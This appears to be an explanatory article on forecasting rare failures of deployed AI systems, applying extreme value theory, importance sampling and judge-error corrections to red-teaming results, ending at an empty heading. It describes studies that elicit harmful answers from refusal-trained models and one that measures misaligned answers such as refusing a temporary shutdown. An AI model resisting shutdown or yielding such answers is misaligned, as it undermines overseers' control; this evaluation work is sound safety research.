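# Evaluating AI deployment risk when input conditions drift over time

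## Return periods, extreme values and drifting inputs

The deployment risk of an AI system is the chance that it fails severely once people are using it. Before release, a developer estimates that chance by running the system on a limited number of test inputs, called an evaluation set. The first problem is that evaluation sets are small compared with deployment traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A system with a 0.3% chance of failing on each input would still get through 1,000 test inputs without a failure about one time in twenty. If it then served a million inputs a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day.

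The inputs also change after release. People find new uses for the system and its developer connects new tools, so the test inputs slowly stop resembling the traffic. This change over time in the distribution of inputs that a deployed system receives is called input drift. A forecast of rare failures therefore has to extrapolate from a few inputs to very many, and also from today's inputs to next year's.

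Engineers who design flood defenses have a similar problem. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) describes a sea wall that has to hold for 100 years at a site with perhaps ten years of sea-level records. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the probability of events more extreme than any in the record. Applying it to AI rests partly on experiment and partly on argument. Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation to larger numbers of inputs on language models, using queries written by another model. The vocabulary of return periods is borrowed from hydrology by analogy.

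### Exceedance probability, return period and return level

The exceedance probability, p, is the chance that the largest value in one period, such as a day or a month, passes a threshold that the system should stay below. The return period is the average waiting time until that happens, which equals 1/p periods if p is the same in every period. The return level is the threshold that corresponds to a chosen return period. In a flood record, for example, the 100-year return level is the height that the highest water of any given year has a 1% chance of exceeding.

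The formula 1/p comes from the geometric distribution. The first exceedance falls in period k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, because the k − 1 periods before it must have no exceedance. The mean of k is 1/p.

Now let a severe failure have a 1% chance of occurring in any month. The return period is 100 months, a little over eight years, which is easy to misread as eight quiet years. The chance of at least one failure within n months is

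1 − (1 − p)^n

and with p = 0.01 this comes to 11% within 12 months, about 50% within 69 months and 63% within 100. There is also a 13% chance that 200 months go by with no failure at all. A few very long waits pull the average up, so the first failure usually arrives before the return period is over.

The period can also be a single query. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and users send a million queries, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is again about 63%. (This is roughly 1 − 1/e, which appears whenever the number of trials equals a long return period.) One expected failure therefore means a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. For catastrophic failures, the relevant figure is the 63% chance of at least one.

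The same arithmetic limits what testing can find. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations to an unreleased OpenAI model and count how often it misbehaves. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%.

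### Why averages say little about maxima

An evaluator must still estimate the failure probability p when the failure has never happened. A count of zero failures gives only an upper bound on p. A better estimate requires a risk score, a continuous measure of how close an input brings the system to failure, so that near misses also provide information. The evaluator then has to estimate the largest score among many more inputs than anyone has tested.

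The average score is a poor guide to the probability of extreme values. A normal and an exponential distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation, yet a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is over 8,000 times more likely under the exponential, with a probability of about 1 in 400 compared with about 3 in 10 million under the normal.

Real data can be even more lopsided. Smith and Weissman's *Extreme Values* analyses 15 years of large insurance claims by a multinational oil company. The largest of the 393 claims was about 100 times the average and made up 26% of the total, and the ten largest made up 55%. An analyst who had seen only the other 392 would have put the average a quarter lower and had little reason to expect a claim of that size. There is also some direct evidence on this point from language models. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst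 query by fitting a curve to all the scores, they underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that used only the highest scores.

If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, the largest of n independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)^n. This formula is exact, but its usefulness is limited because raising F(x) to the nth power magnifies any error in F(x). With 10,000 draws, F(x) = 0.9999 gives a 37% chance that no draw exceeds x, while F(x) = 0.9998 gives 14%. Hardly any evaluation set is large enough to tell those two values of F(x) apart.

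### The distribution of block maxima

Extreme value theory gets around this by looking for a shape that the distribution of the maximum approaches whatever F is. Divide the record into blocks of equal length, say days, and keep the largest value in each. Fisher and Tippett first stated the central result, and Gnedenko later derived it more rigorously: if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to any limiting distribution as n grows, that limit belongs to one of three types. A single formula, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, covers them all. The probability that a block maximum is at most z is

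G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

for values of z that make the square bracket positive. When ξ is zero the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(z − μ)/σ] }.

The location μ sets where the maxima lie, so raising it shifts the whole distribution upwards. The scale σ sets how widely they spread. The shape ξ governs the upper tail, where most of the danger lies. If ξ is above zero (the Fréchet type), the tail is heavy, so the probability of exceeding a high value x shrinks only like a power of x. If ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), that probability shrinks exponentially. If ξ is below zero (the Weibull type), no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ.

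Solving G(z) = 1 − p for z gives the return level:

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−log(1 − p)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

or μ − σ log[−log(1 − p)] when the shape is zero. The table gives the result for a location of 0 and a scale of 1.

| Return period, in blocks | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |

The three columns are so close at ten blocks that they would be hard to tell apart using a short record, but at 1,000 blocks the heavy-tailed level is four times the bounded one. An evaluator who assumes the wrong shape may therefore fit the data well and still get the forecast badly wrong. Coles gives this as the reason to fit the single family instead of picking one of the three types beforehand, since the result then includes the uncertainty about ξ.

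Longer blocks make the limiting formula a better approximation but leave fewer maxima to fit. Cycles in the data also affect the choice of block length. Coles points out that three-month blocks of temperature data mix summer maxima with winter ones, so the maxima no longer share a distribution. Daily blocks of AI traffic would have the same problem if weekend use differs from weekday use.

### Peaks over threshold

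Keeping one value per block also wastes data, since the second-worst input on a bad day may be worse than anything in the following month. The method of peaks over threshold keeps every value above some high threshold u and models the excess, y, by which each one passes it. For high enough u the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess of at most y is

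H(y) = 1 − [1 + ξy/s]^(−1/ξ)

or 1 − exp(−y/s) when ξ is zero. The shape ξ is the same number as in the GEV distribution for the same data, with the same three kinds of tail. The scale s depends on the threshold, through s = σ + ξ(u − μ). There is no separate location parameter, because u does that work.

The probability of exceeding some high level x is the fraction of all values that exceed u, which is easy to count, multiplied by the probability from the fitted distribution that an excess is larger than x − u. Coles does this for 17,531 daily rainfall readings. With u = 30, there are 152 exceedances, and the estimated shape is 0.184 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.383). The estimated 100-year return level is 106.3 (95% interval 65.6 to 147.0). Coles doubts even this wide interval, because rainfall exceeded its lower end six times in 48 years of data. A better method of calculating intervals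 can fix part of this problem, but the daily readings still yield only 152 useful observations, and an evaluation set of 1,000 inputs shrinks in the same way.

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) report in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that the approximation holds for a large majority of well-known distributions. They also note that any guarantee about a region without data needs an added assumption, because there is no information there. Here the assumption is that the tail continues to behave beyond the data as it does near their edge.

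### Stationarity

The simple formulas for waiting times and maxima also assume that every value is drawn independently from one distribution that never changes.

The independence assumption is easier to relax than the assumption that every value has the same distribution. A series is stationary if any run of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever in the series it starts, even if neighbouring values depend on one another. Coles shows that block maxima of a stationary series still follow a GEV distribution, with the same shape parameter as for independent values, provided that extreme values far apart in time are nearly independent. But dependence can reduce the effective number of draws. If extremes tend to arrive in pairs, n values behave roughly like n/2 independent ones. In a deployed AI system, extremes could cluster because a user finds a working attack and sends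 it several times in an afternoon.

The assumption that the distribution stays the same is much harder to drop. Coles makes this point about 65 years of annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia. The record shows no strong sign of a trend, but a "1000-year return level" is meaningful only if the sea and the climate stay as they are. He prefers to describe it as a level that has a low probability of occurring in a given year under current conditions. AI developers have more reason than oceanographers to be this careful, because the conditions their systems face can change in a week.

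### How deployment breaks the assumption

The simplest change is growth in exposure, the number of inputs processed in a period. Suppose each input has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a severe failure and the system processes 10 million inputs a month. The monthly exceedance probability is then 1%, as in the earlier example. If traffic grows tenfold and stays there, the monthly probability rises to 9.5% and the return period falls from 100 months to about 10.5, even though no individual input is more dangerous than before. For a GEV distribution with a shape of zero, ten times as many inputs per block raise the location by 2.3 times the scale and leave the scale unchanged.

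When the shares of different kinds of input in the traffic drift, the average risk per input changes. Suppose ordinary chat fails once in a billion inputs, and agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands on its own, fails once in 10 million. If agentic coding grows from 5% to 30% of the traffic, the average failure probability rises about fivefold, even if total volume stays constant. Jones and colleagues treat this effect separately from the effect of scale. Their forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a beta test would not address shifts over time.

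Several studies have measured such drift in chat traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that simple information lookup fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot between the first and last ten days of the study period, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. More demanding information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% on Bing Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also analyzed WildChat, found large changes in topic shares over time; writing often made up between a third and a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics each participant raised widened steadily, with a marked rise after GPT-4o's release, and that health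 and mental health came up more often.

The drift is real and can be fast. Copilot and WildChat moved in opposite directions, which suggests that one service's trend doesn't reliably predict another's. These figures only measure topic shares, though, and a shift between two equally safe topics doesn't change the failure probability.

The same input can also come to produce a different result. This can happen because the developer updates the model or rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. It can also happen when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, an agent that inspects a code repository will find different files there next month. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one OpenAI model than from that model to the next. They could not attribute this to drifting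 inputs alone, because OpenAI had also been updating system prompts during the same weeks.

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the inputs in one case by running GPT-5.4 both on conversations from its own deployment and on older ones from the time of GPT-5.2. If their test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error from the change in conversations would have been a modest 2.5-fold or so. But this result applies to misbehaviour common enough to count in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and they caution against reading it as robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

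Each kind of change calls for different information. If exposure grows, a traffic count is enough to correct the forecast. If the mix of inputs drifts, the forecast needs a separate failure probability for each kind of input, including kinds too rare to test properly before release. If the system itself has changed, the old test results may be wrong even for the inputs that produced them. Any of these changes can make p, which the formulas treat as constant, vary from period to period. The expected wait is then no longer 1/p, which is why TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* replaces the traditional definition.

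## Defining the failure and measuring how close each input comes to it

The return period depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure, so two teams could study the same logs and report return periods that differ by a factor of ten without either making a mistake.

### Choosing the event, the unit and the period

Most safety tests score each response and count it as a failure if the score passes a threshold. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) varied that threshold for a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to score each story's toxicity. For one opening line, about one story in 23,000 counted as toxic with the threshold at 5, and one in 3,500 with the threshold at 3, although the model was the same. Definitions of harm also change as people identify new risks, so it is worth storing the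 responses and their scores as well as the pass/fail results.

A program can apply some definitions of failure, such as whether an agent deleted a file, but advice has to be read to judge whether it is harmful, and at large volumes the reader is usually another language model. If the judge misses failures, the estimated return period will be too long. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the defects. If that judge raised no false alarms, a return period calculated from its flags would be about five times too long.

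The unit of exposure can be a response, a conversation or a whole agent task. If each response has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing and an agent task takes 200 responses, about one task in 5,000 fails. It is therefore a mistake to multiply a failure rate per response by a number of tasks. Converting between the two rates this way works only when each failure occurs within a single response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. Each call may look acceptable on its own, so the unit has to be the task.

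The length of the period matters most when failures are frequent. If a system has a 1% chance of failing on any day, its return period is 100 days. If the period is a year instead of a day, the exceedance probability is 97.4% and the return period is 1.03 years, or about 375 days. The yearly figure is longer because several failures in one year count only once, and a return period can never be shorter than one period. The period should therefore be short compared with the expected time between failures. For a drifting system, it should also be short enough that the input mix hardly changes within it.

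Failures can also cluster. In one year, for example, three users might each find a working attack and use it in two conversations, getting two failing responses in each conversation.

| What the evaluator counts | Number in the year | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing responses | 12 | 1 month |
| Conversations with a failing response | 6 | 2 months |
| Attacks | 3 | 4 months |

The first row is the right one if every failing response does separate harm, for instance by exposing another person's data. The last row is closer to what matters if the developer would fix the flaw after the first failure. Hydrologists often count high readings as one flood unless a set number of days with lower readings separates them, and an evaluator could group failures from one user or one technique the same way. The choice also affects the chance of a month without failures. Twelve independent failures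 a year leave about 37% of months free of failures, whereas three independent bursts leave about 78% free.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

With the event settled, the simplest test is to run n inputs and count failures. If the count is zero, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which a clean run would have happened only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

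because −log(0.05) is very nearly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 inputs shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To bring the bound down to one in 10 million, the evaluator needs 30 million clean trials. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the true probability is far below 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, so it cannot separate one in 10 billion from one in 100 billion billion.

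The rule of three uses only the fact that each response passed. For example, two systems might each pass all 1,000 test inputs, where a risk score of 0.75 counts as failure. Every response from the first system scores zero, while 40 responses from the second score 0.5. The rule gives both systems the same upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, though the second came much closer to failing. A continuous risk score records those 40 near misses, and the peaks-over-threshold method can use them.

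This only helps if the score rises as the failure gets closer. Yang and colleagues note that a yes-or-no score for an event like deleted data has no intermediate values to learn from. The ideal score would be the probability, at each point in the agent's work, that the data eventually gets deleted. But before the agent has done anything, that is the same probability the evaluator is trying to estimate, so in practice the score has to be a proxy. Some proxies are coarse. One widely used judge of harmful answers returns only five values between 0 and 1, which leaves very few levels for fitting a tail.

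### Elicitation probability

A better-behaved score belongs to the input instead of the response. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on another. The elicitation probability of an input, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If c is the input, x a response drawn from the model and h(x) equals 1 when the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise, then

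Q(c) = P[h(x) = 1 given c]

The elicitation probability Q is continuous even when the judge's output is only yes or no. Two inputs that both get a safe response in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in 100 million. The average of Q over all traffic is the failure probability per response. The highest values of Q identify the most dangerous inputs, and forecasts for larger deployments extrapolate from these values.

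The direct way to measure Q is to send the same input k times and take the fraction of failures. This estimate's relative standard error is roughly 1/√(kQ), so measuring a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million responses to a single input. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries from five models trained to refuse. The queries had no added tricks to get round the models' refusals. A judge model scored every response, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. For comparison, the study also took one response per query with the randomness switched off. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful output.

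| Model | One response, no randomness | 10,000 sampled responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from about five queries to about 232. The models' ranking can also change. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per query it gave harmful answers to more. An evaluator who compared the two models on one response per query would have learned little about which is safer under heavy use.

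One harmful response in 10,000 is enough to put a query in the second column's group, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that the model answers harmful requests 74% of the time.

### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling wastes nearly all its effort on refusals. Importance sampling draws responses from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the modification. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x to the input, and q(x) the probability that the copy gives it, the estimate from k responses is

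Q̂(c) = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response one time in 10,000 and the copy gives it one time in ten. That is 1,000 times too often, so each appearance is weighted by 1/1,000. The response's average contribution is then 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000, which is the original model's rate. The same cancellation, q × p/q = p, happens for every harmful response, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is exactly Q. This requires the copy to have some chance of producing every harmful response that the original can produce.

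An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run, which is usually all the evaluator does. If the copy rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces more often, most runs miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run includes it and gives one that is far too high. Long responses make this worse because the weight p/q is a product of one ratio for each token, the word fragments a model writes in. If the copy's token probabilities were all 1% above the original's, the probabilities the two models give a 1,000-token response would differ by a factor of about 21,000. Whole agent tasks are longer than that. Angell and colleagues note that in a conversation, the estimate also needs a model of how the user replies.

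Angell and colleagues kept the copy close to the original and chose the version that should give the least variable estimates. With 1,000 samples per query, their results mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from about 500 samples. The reduction was similar when they measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in answer to ordinary questions. The comparison is weakest for probabilities much below one in 10,000, where the method would be most useful, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to estimate them reliably.

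Estimates that need less compute also make it practical to test how much wording matters. Another model rephrased 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at producing harmful answers. The rewordings often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first number is far too small to check directly, and picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. But direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

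Input drift can therefore make traffic more dangerous even when the topics and their proportions stay the same, if people start phrasing their requests differently. A test set with only one wording per request cannot measure this increase in risk.

### Cheaper and deeper estimates

Other groups have tried to reach rarer events or use less computation on each one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a general framework in which the evaluator chooses a score, estimates how often extreme values occur, and then studies the responses that produced them. The sampling method cuts a response at some point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. The samples are then reweighted to correct for that preference. The method does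 not require a modified copy of the model.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests its method on a very small model trained on children's stories, measuring how often the model writes text that a standard formula rates as hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generations were enough to study outputs that should occur once in 100 trillion samples. That rate is too low to confirm by direct sampling. When the team doubled the length of the runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they trust little more than the order of magnitude.

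Many of the extreme texts were nonsense. One was a syllable repeated more than 50 times, which the formula counts as a very long word. Any risk score could go wrong in the same way, so an evaluator should read the highest-scoring responses before fitting a tail to their scores.

Yang and colleagues concentrated on events whose true probability they could establish separately. They tested more than 300, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Their method trains the modified copy to make the event more likely while limiting how unstable the weights become. In the setting easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for such events still averaged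 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. They also tried Dorman and colleagues' method, but it produced no hits on events rarer than about one in 100,000. Because it proceeds by small changes, it suits a score that rises gradually but not an isolated failure.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) avoid the weights in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measure the failure rate in the blends where it is high, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, they took harmful prompts that had produced no compliance in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000. They did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. However, this result measures how well the method ranks prompts, and it could rank them correctly while getting every probability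 wrong by a factor of ten. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be in other settings.

Liu and colleagues' method uses only the original model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that look likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values for three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can also estimate. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, their best version roughly halved the samples needed. The reference value for that story is based on about 13 hits in a million samples and is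 uncertain by more than a quarter, so small differences between methods mean little.

The method of Liu and colleagues has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. When they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples, the best versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low. The samples for that estimate had come from a copy of the model tuned to the old definition.

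How to compare estimators depends on which errors matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a different quantity, the chance that a randomly drawn input makes a small model produce a particular next token. Some estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events, so the paper proposes an error measure that stays finite at zero, unlike the usual ones, and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily. The paper's own method often did best when both kinds of error were penalised equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised much more. The second comparison seems more relevant to severe failures.

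### When the judge is wrong more often than the system

All of these methods take the judge's verdict as the truth. A judge has a sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches, and a specificity, the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, then

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

When θ is tiny, the second term dominates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 decides whether two review comments make a similar point, and found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Suppose a safety judge did as well on a million responses, of which 100 were real failures. It would catch 87 of them and raise about 32,000 false alarms. The apparent return period would be 31 responses, when the true one is 10,000. Even with a specificity of 0.9999, the judge would raise about 100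 false alarms, slightly more than the number of real failures it caught.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for θ:

θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

People label a calibration set to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty from that set. The correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity causes a large relative error in the result. The GPT-5.4 figure is based on three mistakes in 94 dissimilar pairs, which is consistent with a false alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%. By the rule of three, showing that a judge raises false alarms less than once in 10,000 responses requires about 30,000 responses that people have labelled acceptable,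 with the judge flagging none of them.

Drift can also make the correction unreliable. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of failures changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that those error rates may change. One judge could barely tell right from wrong biology answers by one model (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09) but did better on another model's answers (0.38). In the biology test, reusing one calibration set for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. If users move towards subjects where the judge is weak, the flagged rate can change while the true failure rate stays the same, so a developer needs fresh human labels from recent traffic.

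If a judge flags nothing, no correction to that count of zero can recover any failures it missed. If the judge's sensitivity is known, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(sensitivity × n). For a judge that catches one failure in five, the bound is 15/n.

False alarms could also account for some of the results in the table from Angell and colleagues, who list judge error among their limitations. If their judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, then 63% of queries that produced only safe responses would still have at least one flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples. The error rate was probably lower than that, because only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B had a flagged response. If the judge erred equally often on every query, its false alarm rate could be at most about one in 50,000, which is too low to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge did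 much worse on that model's responses. Queries with only one or two flagged responses remain doubtful, but a person could check those responses by reading them.

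## Forecasting the worst case when inputs do not change

An evaluator who has measured the elicitation probability of 1,000 test inputs knows how dangerous the worst of them is. A deployed model may receive 100,000 inputs, and the worst of those will probably be more dangerous. Jones and colleagues forecast how much more dangerous by fitting a straight line to the highest test results and extending it. They assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so the forecast covers growth in the number of inputs but not drift.

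### The straight-line forecast

The first step converts each elicitation probability p to an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score increases with the probability and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on an extended line converts back to a valid probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Next, the evaluator takes the ten highest scores and estimates the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all inputs that would score higher. The highest of 1,000 scores gets a survival probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the tenth highest about 1 in 100. An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten points gives a and b in

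log S = aψ + b

Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one input in n should exceed:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose the fitted line passes through a score of −2.0 at 1 in 100 and −1.5 at 1 in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Then a is −4.6 and b is −13.8, and the score rises by 0.5 each time n grows tenfold. At 1 in 100,000, the score is therefore −0.5, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 19%.

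| One input in | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% |

An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs covers only the first two rows, and the other three are forecasts. Extending the probabilities without converting them would not work, because the probability grows about 18-fold between the first two rows, and two more such steps would take it to an impossible 380%.

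### What the straight line assumes

A straight line on this scale corresponds to a Gumbel tail, the extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues explain the choice of a straight line partly by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used. Searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer, so they expected a similar pattern. When they plotted the highest scores, many but not all lay close to a line.

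The assumption has a large effect on the forecast. A generalized Pareto tail with a shape of −0.2 can pass through the same two points as the line in the example, but it gives 7% at 1 in 100,000, where the line gives 19%. With a shape of 0.2, it gives 56%. Ten scores are too few to show which shape is right, because the standard error of a shape estimated from ten values is about 0.3. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test which type of tail fits and to put uncertainty ranges on the forecasts.

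### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 19%. The true value would vary between deployments even if the evaluator knew the line exactly. In nine deployments out of ten, it would be between 12% and 42%.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. With a threshold of 50%, the line in the example gives a frequency of one query in 5.4 million. This measure suits a developer who worries about queries that reliably elicit the behaviour, such as an attack that people could share.

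The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the queries. If n is one day's traffic, the aggregate risk is the daily exceedance probability, so it leads most directly to a return period. Jones and colleagues calculate it by simulation. They draw each query's elicitation probability at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the extended line for queries too rare to appear in testing.

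The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If the 1,000 riskiest of the 100,000 queries in the example lie on the line, their elicitation probabilities add up to about 5.4. The developer should then expect about five harmful responses, and the chance of at least one is over 99%, even though the riskiest query produces one only 19% of the time. Blocking the ten riskiest queries would prevent only about one of the five.

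### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals generated 100,000 queries designed to get the answer out of another model. The researchers divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the worst query in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

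For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The table gives the mean error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast that is ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
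| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very bad misses must have raised the average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which could be far below one in a trillion. The average error in the probability itself was under 0.02 in every setting.

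Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced the mean error in forecasts of worst-query risk from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline hardly improved. The straight-line forecast was too low in only 34% of cases, whereas an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. The straight-line forecast therefore tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer direction.

In an experiment more relevant to developers, researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the share of responses that contained a key term from the correct answer. In some trials, every query in the evaluation set had an elicitation probability below 50%, but at least one in the deployment set was above it. The forecast exceeded 50% in 75% of these trials, whereas a developer who took the worst test result as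 the worst case would have missed all of them. However, the deployment sets were at most 100 times larger than the evaluation sets.

The method also worked on inputs that nobody had designed to cause harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions under each prompt, for example whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. The method had a mean error of 0.05 in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when free to act.

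Better measurements of elicitation probability might improve the forecasts. Angell and colleagues criticize the earlier work for relying on hand-made stand-ins for risk, such as the probability of one fixed sentence. They use their importance-sampling estimates instead and report accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their estimates could also be used as inputs to the forecasts.

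Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 in their experiments, because checking a forecast for a real deployment would take millions or billions of queries. They also always drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, although they expect users to take models into new settings and attackers to adjust their queries to the model.

### Sampling noise and curved tails

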